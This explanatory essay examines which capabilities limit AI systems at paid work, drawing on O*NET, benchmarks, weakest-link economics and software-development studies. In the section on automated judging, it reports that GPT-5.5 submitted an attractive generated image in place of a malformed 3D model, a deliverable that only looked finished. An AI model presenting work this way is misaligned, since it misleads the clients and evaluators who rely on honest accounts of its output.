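# Which capabilities limit AI systems' ability to do economically valuable work

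## What it means for a capability to limit AI at work

Economically valuable work consists of tasks that someone pays for or would pay for. AI systems built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, now do a growing share of it. They write code, draft reports and, as *agents*, carry out long sequences of steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Economists and developers disagree about how much this will affect the economy. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) contrasts two forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add roughly 0.9–1.6% to GDP over a decade, while Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, thinks it could bring growth of 10–20% a year.

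Test results alone would support Amodei's view. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models saturate new benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) year after year. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates one model from another. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of that name scored 72.6% even on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer workflows that is not yet saturated.

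Scores are much lower on paid assignments. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, which average 28.9 hours of human work (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). Anthropic's model Fable 5 had the best result in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, producing work at least as acceptable as the professional's on 15.8% of the projects. That result dates from July 2026, when Clark (2026) gave a slightly higher figure of 16.1% in *Import AI 464*. The share varies widely between tests. The best agent completed 45.9% of the 122 professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*.

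AI agents may fall short at work because they lack an ability or because something outside them limits what they can do. Telling these causes apart requires describing the work in more detail than a job title does.

### How O*NET describes work

Wan and colleagues take their description from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and Agents' Last Exam also refers to it in choosing its industries. O*NET covers 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks. Each task belongs to exactly one occupation, according to O*NET's *Task Statements*. A task counts as *core* if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0, and as *supplemental* otherwise.

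Each O*NET task belongs to one occupation, so O*NET also defines 2,087 *detailed work activities* (DWAs) that occupations can share. O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* links each activity to several tasks, and through them to every occupation that requires it. A task may involve more than one activity. O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* groups each detailed activity under one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity under one broad activity.

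Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, of whom the United States had about 1.6 million in 2024, are a convenient example. O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* breaks the occupation into 28 tasks and 20 detailed work activities. Clerks classify and record figures, process payroll, reconcile bank transactions and prepare trial balances. They match order forms with invoices, check that postings are entered and coded correctly, and report discrepancies. They also answer the telephone, see that the books comply with company policy, and deposit cash and checks. Perfect arithmetic alone would not enable an AI system to deposit the cash.

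The same entry separately lists abilities, including written comprehension, number facility and "problem sensitivity", which means noticing that something is wrong or about to go wrong, without necessarily solving it. In the National Center for O*NET Development's *Data Dictionary* (2026), each skill of an occupation has one rating for its importance and another for the level the occupation requires. These categories and ratings describe people, so applying them to AI carries some risk. An employer who hires a clerk for her reading can count on her also remembering last week's correspondence, but a model that reads well does not reliably have the other abilities a person would bring to the job.

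### Capability, performance, usefulness and deployment

A *capability* is an ability that a system can apply to many tasks. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from *performance*, a system's score on a particular test under particular conditions. *Usefulness* is the difference the system's work makes to someone who would otherwise have to do the task or pay for it, and *deployment* is actual use in business. People often conflate the four, assuming that a gain in one will mean a gain in the next.

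Suppose a firm uses a model to check its suppliers' invoices, but the firm's *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, passes on only the first page of each file. If the firm switches to a model that reads documents better, the new model may score no higher on the firm's test. The harness also affects results in practice. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 spreadsheet-modelling tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT.

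The firm repairs the harness, and the model now extracts 99% of the fields correctly. The clerk cannot tell which 1% are wrong, so she still checks every invoice, and the better score saves her no time. The Center for AI Safety had a similar problem when it built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. Its staff set the judge's threshold so that it agreed with human evaluators on older models, then applied it to newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator instead of the project's 3D model, which was untextured and malformed. A judge has to open the project in the proper software to discover this.

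Hong and colleagues give three reasons why AI systems do better on benchmarks than at real work. Benchmark designers often calibrate tests against earlier AI systems rather than a human standard, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on a particular test. The three work at the research organisation Epoch AI, which tried six models on its own staff's tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Two of the six held the top places on Epoch's index of capabilities.

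If the model flagged the fields it was unsure of, the clerk could check only those and save an hour a day. The firm might still not use it, because nobody has approved the purchase or rearranged the work around it. Wan and colleagues tried to estimate how common such cases are. They had a language model play a worker, break each O*NET task into steps and estimate how much time a chatbot would save at each step. Of the 7,159 tasks with a predicted saving of at least a quarter of the worker's time, 79.4% showed little or no use of Anthropic's Claude. This figure is rough, because the savings were a model's guesses rather than measurements, and Claude's traffic does not include workers who used another company's chatbot. Even with a wide margin for error, there are many tasks where a system could plausibly help and people are not using it.

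### Assisting a worker and replacing one

The savings that Wan and colleagues estimate are a form of *exposure*, the amount of a task's time that AI could save. A task can have high exposure even if a person stays in charge of it throughout. The Remote Labor Index uses a much stricter measure, the *automation rate*, which is the share of projects on which the AI's finished deliverable is at least as acceptable as the paid human's. A draft that falls short of this standard counts as a failure, even if it would save a freelancer ten hours. The index also measures cost savings separately, but it counts them as zero for any project that the agent does not complete to standard.

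An exposure rubric by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which Wan and colleagues use for comparison, combines ability and the need for oversight in a single scale. At its second-highest level, a system can do 80–100% of a task at high quality, but a person must oversee it for reasons of liability or safety, because clients or colleagues expect it, or because the system might on rare occasions fail catastrophically. At the highest level, the system does the whole task without routine oversight, and people are not liable for its errors. A system could therefore stay at the second-highest level because it lacks an ability, such as avoiding rare catastrophic failures, or only because the law requires a person's signature.

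Which ability matters most can depend on whether a person works alongside the AI system. If a clerk processing an invoice with the system finds the purchase order, notices the odd total and phones the supplier, the system needs to read well and do little else. To process the same invoice alone, the system needs all of these abilities, and lacking any one of them could stop it from finishing.

### The counterfactual test

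A *limiting capability* is one whose improvement would increase the amount of work an AI system does acceptably, if its other capabilities and all outside conditions stayed the same. The amount of work here is the number of tasks in a given set that the system completes to a given standard.

Whether an ability limits a system depends on the tasks, the standard and the size of the improvement. An ability can limit a system on tax returns and not matter for payroll. Two abilities can also both be too weak for the same task, so that performance improves only if both are raised. Testing one ability at a time then finds no limit, so a null result does not prove that an ability is good enough. How often this happens depends on how abilities combine and whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

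This test is hard to carry out because nobody can improve a single ability in a trained model and leave the rest unchanged. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in many ways at once, and the conditions of the trial may differ too. For example, Fable 5's automation rate was nearly double the 8.3% of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but the Center for AI Safety also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project, because it costs more to run, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8. The higher rate therefore can't be attributed to any particular ability.

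Researchers can get better evidence that a missing ability limits an agent by supplying that ability from outside. The Center's staff noticed that agents were too optimistic about their own output, so they added a second agent to inspect each deliverable as a demanding client would. The first agent revised its work until the second approved it or the budget ran out. The Center reports that results improved, which suggests that poor self-criticism was one of the limits. It doesn't report how much they improved, and some of the improvement may have come from the extra rounds of work.

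### An invoice check that fails for want of access

One of the clerk's 28 tasks is matching order forms with invoices. A system that reads well might extract the supplier, items and amount correctly from 97 of 100 invoices (invented numbers). To approve any of them, it must also check whether the firm ordered the goods and whether the firm has already paid. Those records are in the accounts, which the system can't access, so it can't complete the task for any of the 100 invoices.

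By this test, the limit is lack of access to the accounts. Raising reading accuracy from 97 to 100 would leave the number of completed checks at zero, while opening the accounts without improving reading could raise it to 97. Once the system has access, reading becomes the limit for the last three invoices. Access may also reveal other weaknesses, such as being unable to operate the accounting software or overlooking a duplicate invoice under a new number. These would be failures of ability rather than access.

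It often helps to compare the system with a competent clerk who has the same files and permissions. She could not check an invoice without the accounts either, so the system's failure to do so does not show a lack of ability. The case is less clear when the information exists but nobody has provided it. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, a Second Thoughts essay from the first half of 2025, quotes Soren Larson's remark that whether agents save people time depends on the context available to them, not on their capability. The same essay lists finding information, asking for help and learning a new job among the abilities that AI lacks. Both can be true. A new clerk also starts without context, but she gets most of it within a few weeks by asking. If a system could have asked and did not, the shortfall is in its ability.

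Wan and colleagues found a case similar to the invoice one in restaurants. Under Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's rubric, the estimated time saving for taking reservations was 80–100%. In the simulation, which went through the job step by step, it was 0–25%, partly because a chatbot with no connection to the waiting list or the messaging system can do little with either.

### Limits outside the system

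Access is one of several limits that do not come from an AI system's abilities. The table shows how each could arise for the firm with the invoices.

| Limit | How it could stop the invoice check | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | The accounts are in software to which the system has no login | Permission to read them |
| Privacy | The firm may not send names and bank details to an outside company | Consent, or a model that runs on the firm's own machines |
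| Law | A person must approve each payment and answer for mistakes | A change in the rules or in who is liable |
| Cost | A run of the agent costs more than the clerk's time | Cheaper models, or more expensive invoices |
| Preference for people | A supplier with a disputed bill wants to talk to a human being | A change of mind among suppliers |

Apart from what a chatbot inherently cannot do, such as physical work, the main obstacles Wan and colleagues identified were privacy and proprietary systems. Cost matters even for well-paid projects. Half of those in the Remote Labor Index had earned the freelancer $200 or less, so an agent that spent its full $150 budget would leave a client little reason to switch. Better technology is least likely to remove the limits set by people's preferences. Second Thoughts gives the examples of people who want a human therapist, or who want to know that a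 human sang a song. The comparison with the imaginary clerk doesn't help identify these preferences, or laws that single out machines, because she would be accepted where an equally able system would not.

Limits on capability can be hard to separate from limits on access. A finance director may refuse a system access to the accounts because she has seen it make mistakes. Access is the limit if we treat her decision as fixed, but reliability is the limit if she would reconsider as the system improves. An analyst has to say which assumption they are making, since the two can give opposite answers for the same firm.

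A trial can also remove most of the outside limits by design. Each project in the Remote Labor Index comes with a written brief and every file needed to complete it, and Scale Labs left out work that involves direct contact with clients. No agent fails because it lacks a login, a privacy waiver or a customer's goodwill. Agents still fall short of the professional's work on more than four-fifths of the projects, so the reasons must lie mostly in the agents, their harnesses and the budgets they run on.

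## When one weak ability limits a whole task

An agent that fails a Remote Labor Index project despite having all the files may still be excellent at most of what the project requires. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, and his co-authors coined the term *jagged frontier* in 2023 to describe this unevenness. AI systems do some work extremely well and other work badly, and people find it hard to predict which. Mollick's examples in *The Shape of AI* include systems that are superhuman at medical diagnosis but bad at fairly simple visual puzzles. He considers memory a major source of the jaggedness, because language models do not permanently learn from new tasks.

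How much a gap like this matters for paid work depends on how abilities combine. If strengths make up for weaknesses, a system with uneven abilities is about as useful as its average ability suggests, but if they don't, one weak ability can make all the others useless.

### The weakest-link argument

The argument that they don't has three premises:

1. The task requires several abilities.
2. Whoever does the task cannot skip any of them.
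3. Strength in one ability does not make up for weakness in another.

If all three hold, the ability that falls furthest short of what the task requires determines the quality of the result. In the invoice check, for instance, reading every invoice perfectly does not make up for failing to notice a duplicate.

Economists usually trace the idea to Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, published in 1993. Colyer (2015), in *The O-Ring Theory of DevOps*, explains that its inspiration was the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when the failure of one O-ring, a rubber seal, destroyed the whole craft. In Kremer's model the value of a product is the quality of each step multiplied together:

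V = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q lies between 0 (worthless) and 1 (perfect). Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Because the q values are multiplied, small errors also compound over a long series of steps, which is a problem of reliability.

Kremer wrote about steps in production, but his formula can also apply to abilities if each one contributes a separate factor. If a system has four abilities at 0.95 and one at 0.5, the product is 0.41. Raising one of the strong abilities to 1 increases the product to 0.43, while raising the weak one to 0.6 increases it to 0.49. Even raising all four strong abilities to 1 would give only 0.5, because the product can't exceed its smallest factor. The strong abilities still matter, because the product would drop to 0.20 if all four fell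 to 0.8.

These figures hold only if failures are independent. If the invoices that are hard to read are also hard to match, more of the errors fall on the same invoices, and the system's overall success rate could be as high as 0.5 instead of 0.41.

### From averages to minimums

Kremer's product is only one way of combining abilities. The *weighted power mean* covers a whole range of them, from full compensation to none:

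M = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

Each x is the level of one ability, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The exponent p determines how far strengths make up for weaknesses. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low values count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity, only the lowest value counts. The table shows the results for four equally weighted abilities at levels 4, 4, 4 and 1, and how they change when one ability improves by one level.

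| Type of mean | p | Levels 4, 4, 4, 1 | A strong ability rises to 5 | The weak ability rises to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 3.25 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Geometric | 0 (as a limit) | 2.83 | 2.99 | 3.36 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 2.29 | 2.35 | 3.20 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the arithmetic row, it makes no difference which ability improves. In the minimum row, only the weak ability matters, as in the strict weakest-link argument. Kremer's model corresponds to the geometric row, where a weak ability greatly lowers the result but improving a strong one still helps. Some statistical models for testing capability thresholds use a soft minimum, which is a smoothed version of the minimum.

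If the three strong abilities improved without limit, the geometric mean would also grow without limit, but the harmonic mean would never exceed 4. The right value of p therefore matters a great deal for a system that is already superhuman at some things, and it has to come from evidence about the task.

### Ways around a weak ability

People who use AI at work can often make one of the premises false, most simply by giving the system a tool. A model that is poor at arithmetic can use a calculator, and then it only needs to recognise when a calculation is necessary and enter the right numbers. The Center for AI Safety did something similar when it added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. However, a tool doesn't always replace the whole ability. For example, a file of notes helps a model that cannot remember last week's work only if the model writes down what it will need.

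A person can also take over the weak step. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply, as in Kremer's theory. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the *focus* mechanism.

Suppose a job has five equally important tasks and a machine takes over one, leaving the worker 25% more time for each of the other four. In the version Imas sets out, quality rises in proportion to time, so the combined quality of those four tasks rises by a factor of 1.25⁴, or 2.44. Total output would be no lower than before even if the machine's work were only 41% as good as the worker's used to be.

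That result depends on the worker having plenty of room to improve. A clerk who performs each of five steps correctly 95% of the time processes about 77% of invoices without error. Even if the extra time made her perfect at four steps, the machine doing the fifth would need to be right 77% of the time to match her old record. The focus mechanism therefore helps most in work such as negotiation or legal strategy, where more attention keeps improving the results.

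Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common measures of exposure, which add up the tasks AI could do, overstate how many workers it will displace. Their argument is weaker for jobs that consist of very few tasks. Imas contrasts a management consultant, who has at least seven or eight tasks, with a long-haul truck driver, whose work is mostly driving. A system that could drive reliably would leave the driver little other work to focus on. Firms also have more reason to pay for automating the last task in a job than the first, because only automating the last one saves the whole wage. A reader of Imas's post pointed out that people in complex jobs might therefore become increasingly valuable until they were suddenly replaced. AI developers could likewise see little effect from years of progress on other abilities until the last weak one reached the level the job required.

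Firms can also reorganise the work. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a hospital whose AI system has started to read scans. The hospital could have one clinician both consult with other doctors and oversee the system, or it could divide these tasks between two specialists. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, adds that AI can change how firms bundle tasks into jobs without automating any of them, by reducing the context that people lose when they hand work over. Reorganisation can also remove the need for an ability. If a firm persuades its suppliers to send invoices as structured data, its system no longer has to read blurred scans of them.

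The weakest-link argument applies to a task as a firm currently organises it. It is most convincing when no tool can do the step the AI is weak at, giving that step to a person would cost more than the AI saves, and the firm can't change the process.

### How much more intelligence would help

Amodei has suggested that people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and what else holds the work back, although developers have tended to hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would overcome its other limits. Jones (2025) turns this question into a model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In the model, the pace of research is a power mean of the output on many research tasks, so it depends on how many of the tasks machines can do, how good machines are at them, and the mean's exponent, p.

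Suppose p is −1, the harmonic case, and machines (including telescopes and centrifuges as well as computers) account for a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast, because people would still need as long as before to do the remaining tasks. If AI handled just half of the machine tasks and became infinitely productive at them, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

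The value of −1 comes from earlier work by Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated it separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1. They compared teams of people, so the figure may not hold for combinations of people and AI. As an everyday check, Jones notes that his computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

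In the model, if infinitely capable AI took over a quarter of the research tasks that people do now, research would go at most 4 times as fast. If it took over 90% of them, research would go at most 225 times as fast. Extending AI to more tasks is therefore worth more than improving it at tasks it already does well. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and much smaller ones in drug development, which depends on experiments. Smaller gains would still matter, since by his estimate, raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make living standards 50 times as high in 150 years.

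Ramani and Wang apply the weakest-link argument to the whole economy in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. They argue that AI's hardest problems constrain its economic effect. They imagine an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times as fast but doesn't speed up construction, the economy might only double in size, because essays can't replace buildings. (The harmonic mean of 100 and 1 is 1.98, which agrees with their figure.) They make the same point about a scientist who has to read papers and then pipette fluids into test tubes, since reading faster doesn't speed up the pipetting.

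Their essay appeared in 2023, before OpenAI trained GPT-5, and its list of unsolved technical problems is out of date. The bottleneck argument doesn't depend on that list, but it holds only if some essential step stays hard for AI. *The Shape of AI* describes an opposing view from the writer Tomas Pueyo, who expects AI's abilities to grow so fast that their unevenness won't matter. A system might remain much worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics and still run one better than any person. Mollick replies that some gaps, such as the lack of lasting memory, may be harder to close than researchers expect. If every ability rises above the level a task requires, the weakest one no longer limits the task, but the mathematics of bottlenecks can't show whether that will happen.

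### Evidence from software development

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks because its steps leave records. A developer writes lines of code and saves related changes together as a *commit*. The developer then opens a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review the changes and add them to the main program. A *release* is a finished version that users can install.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. With all generations of tools combined, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, commits rose by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. The gap was wider for agents that work alongside the developer, which on their own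 increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

The three economists say the gains shrink because people still have to review code and decide what to release. They estimate from this pattern that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. Any value below 1 means that each input is worth more when there is more of the other. An elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to a power mean with p = −3, which lies between the harmonic mean and the minimum. The levels 4, 4, 4 and 1 would then give 1.56.

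The estimate comes from fitting a model that assumes AI plays no part in the last two stages. Nobody measured how long developers spent reviewing. Other factors could explain some of the pattern. An agent may write longer code for the same feature, a team may release new versions on a fixed schedule however much code it has, and low demand could hold software back. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in most of the four marketplaces they examined but no increase in total use, and they could not tell whether the additional applications were poor or hadn't found users yet.

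*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

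The company dealt with this mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became more cursory, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21% of pull requests. Yet the company didn't have to undo changes more often than before, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that such measures miss defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

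Software developers disagree about human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side as seeing it as the bottleneck that prevents AI from delivering its promised gains. The software company StrongDM even tells its agents that people must not review code. The other side wants people to remain accountable at every step. If reviewers are catching serious mistakes, slow review is partly caused by unreliable AI, and a more reliable system would need less review. If they are approving code that was already good enough, the limit is the firm's own procedure.

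Neither study is enough to decide between these for AI in general, because both recorded how much work people and AI completed together without testing the AI's abilities separately. He and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of better models, three of which came out during their study, but could not, because developers were using the tools more heavily every month. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to raise output as much as the real ones had.

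## How capability thresholds are tested

To find out which ability holds a system back on a task, researchers need to measure how much of each ability the task requires (the *demand level*) and how much the system has. The *capability threshold* is the level of ability below which the system's work on the task is not usable. Researchers have looked for thresholds by asking experts, by rating work on scales of human ability, by sorting test questions by what they demand, and by working out what accuracy and cost an employer would accept.

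### Expert judgement

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford named three limits they expected to protect jobs from computers: perception and manipulation (seeing and handling objects), creative intelligence and social intelligence. In 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, listed 18 capabilities, from sensory perception to emotional skills, and estimated how close machines had come to human performance in each.

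The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, made a more recent list from expert interviews, a literature review and a workshop. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues concluded in *Understanding AI Trajectories* that, as of September 2025, AI systems lacked the general cognitive abilities to automate mental work on a large scale. The limitations described in AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* include difficulty with work whose quality is hard to check, tasks that take people a long time and messy surroundings, as well as poor reliability, little learning on the job and a lack of original insight. For each limitation, AISI suggested what would count as progress, such as winning an essay prize whose entries no machine can grade. AISI mostly interviewed people who believe that scaling up language models will be enough to automate most mental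 work, so the list may omit barriers that sceptics would put first.

Later experiments have tested persuasion, which Frey and Osborne counted as a form of social intelligence, their third limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. AI moved their opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. In the last experiment, professional canvassers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers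 raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The experiments also covered only text conversations between strangers. A salesperson who has known a client for years might do better than the debaters, and persuasion is only one part of working with people. Still, it would have been a mistake to rule out AI for written fundraising because it lacked social intelligence.

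In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) thinks such mistakes are typical. He quotes Frey and Osborne's view that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning made this untrue within a decade, because models now do many tasks that nobody knows how to write rules for. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table omits question answering, programming and mathematics, which were among AI's best-known abilities by 2025.

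Economists have also drawn a line between routine tasks, which people can reduce to explicit instructions, and non-routine ones, which rely on know-how that people can't put into words. Many of their newer models instead rank tasks and let the boundary between those done by people and those done by machines move as machines become more productive or cheaper.

Erdil prefers to start from a task's inherent difficulty, using the human brain as proof that a machine could do it. He estimates that developers have used 10³⁰ operations or less so far, and derives a ceiling of 10⁴⁵ from evolution. He assumes that the total needed to discover algorithms as good as the brain's lies between the two. If all 15 orders of magnitude are equally likely and the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is 3 in 15, or 20%. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, but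 argues that the true figure is well above that because developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked.

This estimate doesn't help a firm decide this year whether to let a system approve invoices, because the firm needs to know where the limits are now, even if they all eventually move. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. Using his own approach, he expects AI to match people at scientific reasoning before it matches them at perception and movement, for which evolution gave humans very efficient algorithms. Frey and Osborne's first limit may therefore last longer than the other two.

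Expert lists are most useful for deciding what to test. They identify abilities that might be limiting but rarely specify how much of an ability a particular task needs.

### Scales of ability

Applied psychologists were describing work in terms of abilities long before anyone considered using AI to do it. The best-known system, Edwin Fleishman's, describes a task by the human abilities it requires, as rated by people who know the work. O*NET's ratings of importance and level can differ greatly for the same skill. For a clerk who processes invoices, reading is essential, but the level required is low because invoices are easy to read.

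Scales made for people leave gaps when applied to AI systems. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) points out that O*NET's skills emphasise what distinguishes one adult worker from another and leave out what nearly all adults share, such as knowing that a box still exists after someone carries it out of sight. Employers can assume that job applicants know this, but an AI system might not. Fleishman's list covers basic abilities better, though many of its entries concern strength and coordination, which do not apply to a language model.

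The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, first published in 2025, rate AI rather than jobs. They cover nine areas, including language, vision and manipulation, each rated from 1 to 5, where level 5 is the full range of human ability. The first edition put AI at level 2 or 3 in every area. The ratings describe AI as a whole, so they would be little help to an employer choosing between two models.

As an example, Prunty and colleagues give part of their scale for *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what other people want and believe. Level 0 covers tasks that don't need it, such as solving a Sudoku alone. At level 1, the other person's state of mind is obvious, as when a child drops an ice cream and cries. As a rough guide, they designed the scale so that most adults could meet a level 1 demand and only a small minority could meet a level 5 demand, which is very high. A level 4 demand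 for theory of mind is not necessarily as hard as a level 4 demand for memory, because each scale has its own levels.

A scale can therefore express a threshold, but somebody still has to find out whether a system reaches it.

### Tests annotated by demand

An ordinary benchmark score, such as the 79.8% that DeepSeek's model R1 achieved on a well-known mathematics competition, is a poor guide to which problems a model will fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) aims to predict such failures with a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". A language model rated 16,108 existing test questions on 18 scales that start at 0 and have no upper limit. Eleven of the scales describe cognitive abilities and five describe areas of knowledge. The other two describe how unusual a question is and how much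 it contains, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum, but they don't require better arithmetic.

Zhou and colleagues profile a model by running it on the questions, plotting how its success falls as the demand on each ability rises, and deriving an ability level from each curve. In their example, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a new question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict failure because the system's second ability is two levels too low, and its surplus on the third doesn't make up for that.

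The researchers tested 15 language models. A model's knowledge level depended mostly on its size, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic, mathematics and understanding other minds. A predictor that used the demand levels forecast success on individual questions better than methods that worked directly from the text, especially on new kinds of tasks. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. The *ADELE technical blog* explains that the method defines its abilities in advance, whereas factor analysis extracts them from patterns in the scores.

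#### From test questions to workplace abilities

Prunty and colleagues adapted this method to paid work. They began with 18 abilities that most jobs might need, including several kinds of memory, planning, language and empathy. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, separately rated questions from 22 benchmarks on a scale of 0 to 5 for each ability, which left 19,535 usable questions. The models' ratings barely agreed for *attention and inhibitory control* or *prospective memory* (remembering to do what one had planned, such as sending a promised reminder), so the team dropped both abilities, although both matter at work.

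Questions that demanded a lot of one of the 16 remaining abilities often demanded a lot of others, which made the abilities hard to tell apart. The team therefore merged them into eight dimensions. For example, planning, procedural memory, mental simulation and spatial reasoning became "action planning and simulation".

The statistical model compares the system with each question on each dimension. The *margin* is capability minus demand:

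m = c − D

Here c is the system's estimated capability, on a logarithmic scale, and D is the demand level. The margin is positive if the system has more than the question demands and negative if it has less. It is zero if the question doesn't need that dimension. A soft minimum then combines the margins into a single value:

z = α − (1/τ) × ln[(e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τmₖ)) / k]

Here, k is the number of dimensions the question needs, and α is a constant that the team estimated once for all the systems. τ determines how strongly the lowest margin counts. When τ is near zero, the formula gives the average margin, and when τ is very high, it gives the lowest one. Prunty and colleagues used τ = 1. A standard S-shaped curve turns z into a probability of answering correctly.

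As an invented example, suppose a question needs four dimensions, a system's margins on them are 3, 3, 3 and −1, and α is zero. Its chance of success is 58%. Raising one of the strong margins to 4 adds only about 0.3 percentage points, while raising the weak one to 0 increases the chance to 78%. The model therefore assumes most of the weakest-link argument.

It does so by assumption. To choose τ, the team simulated answers from 20 invented systems with known abilities and checked how well the method recovered those abilities. A value of 1 worked well because it made the dimensions easier to tell apart. But the simulations used the same formula as the analysis, so they can't show whether abilities really combine this way on tests or at work.

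#### Strongest and weakest dimensions

The six systems came from Google and OpenAI. The table gives the average capability estimate for each dimension and the average share of correct answers on the questions that required that dimension. The last column gives the strongest correlation, ignoring the sign, between each dimension's estimate and that of any other dimension. The closer this is to 1, the harder it is to tell the two dimensions apart.

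| Dimension | Average capability | Correct answers | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 5.59 | 59.0% | 0.27 |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% | 0.23 |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% | 0.40 |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 58.8% | 0.33 |
| Episodic memory (events) | 3.23 | 56.0% | 0.31 |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% | 0.61 |
| Instrumental reasoning (causes and uses of things) | 1.22 | 56.8% | 0.66 |
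| Object permanence | 0.29 | 45.8% | 0.73 |

The systems scored highest on the dimensions people would expect of a chatbot and lowest on those concerning planning, causes and objects. Better models had their largest lead in planning and control. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest overall, scored 4.25 on action planning, and the next best system scored 2.37.

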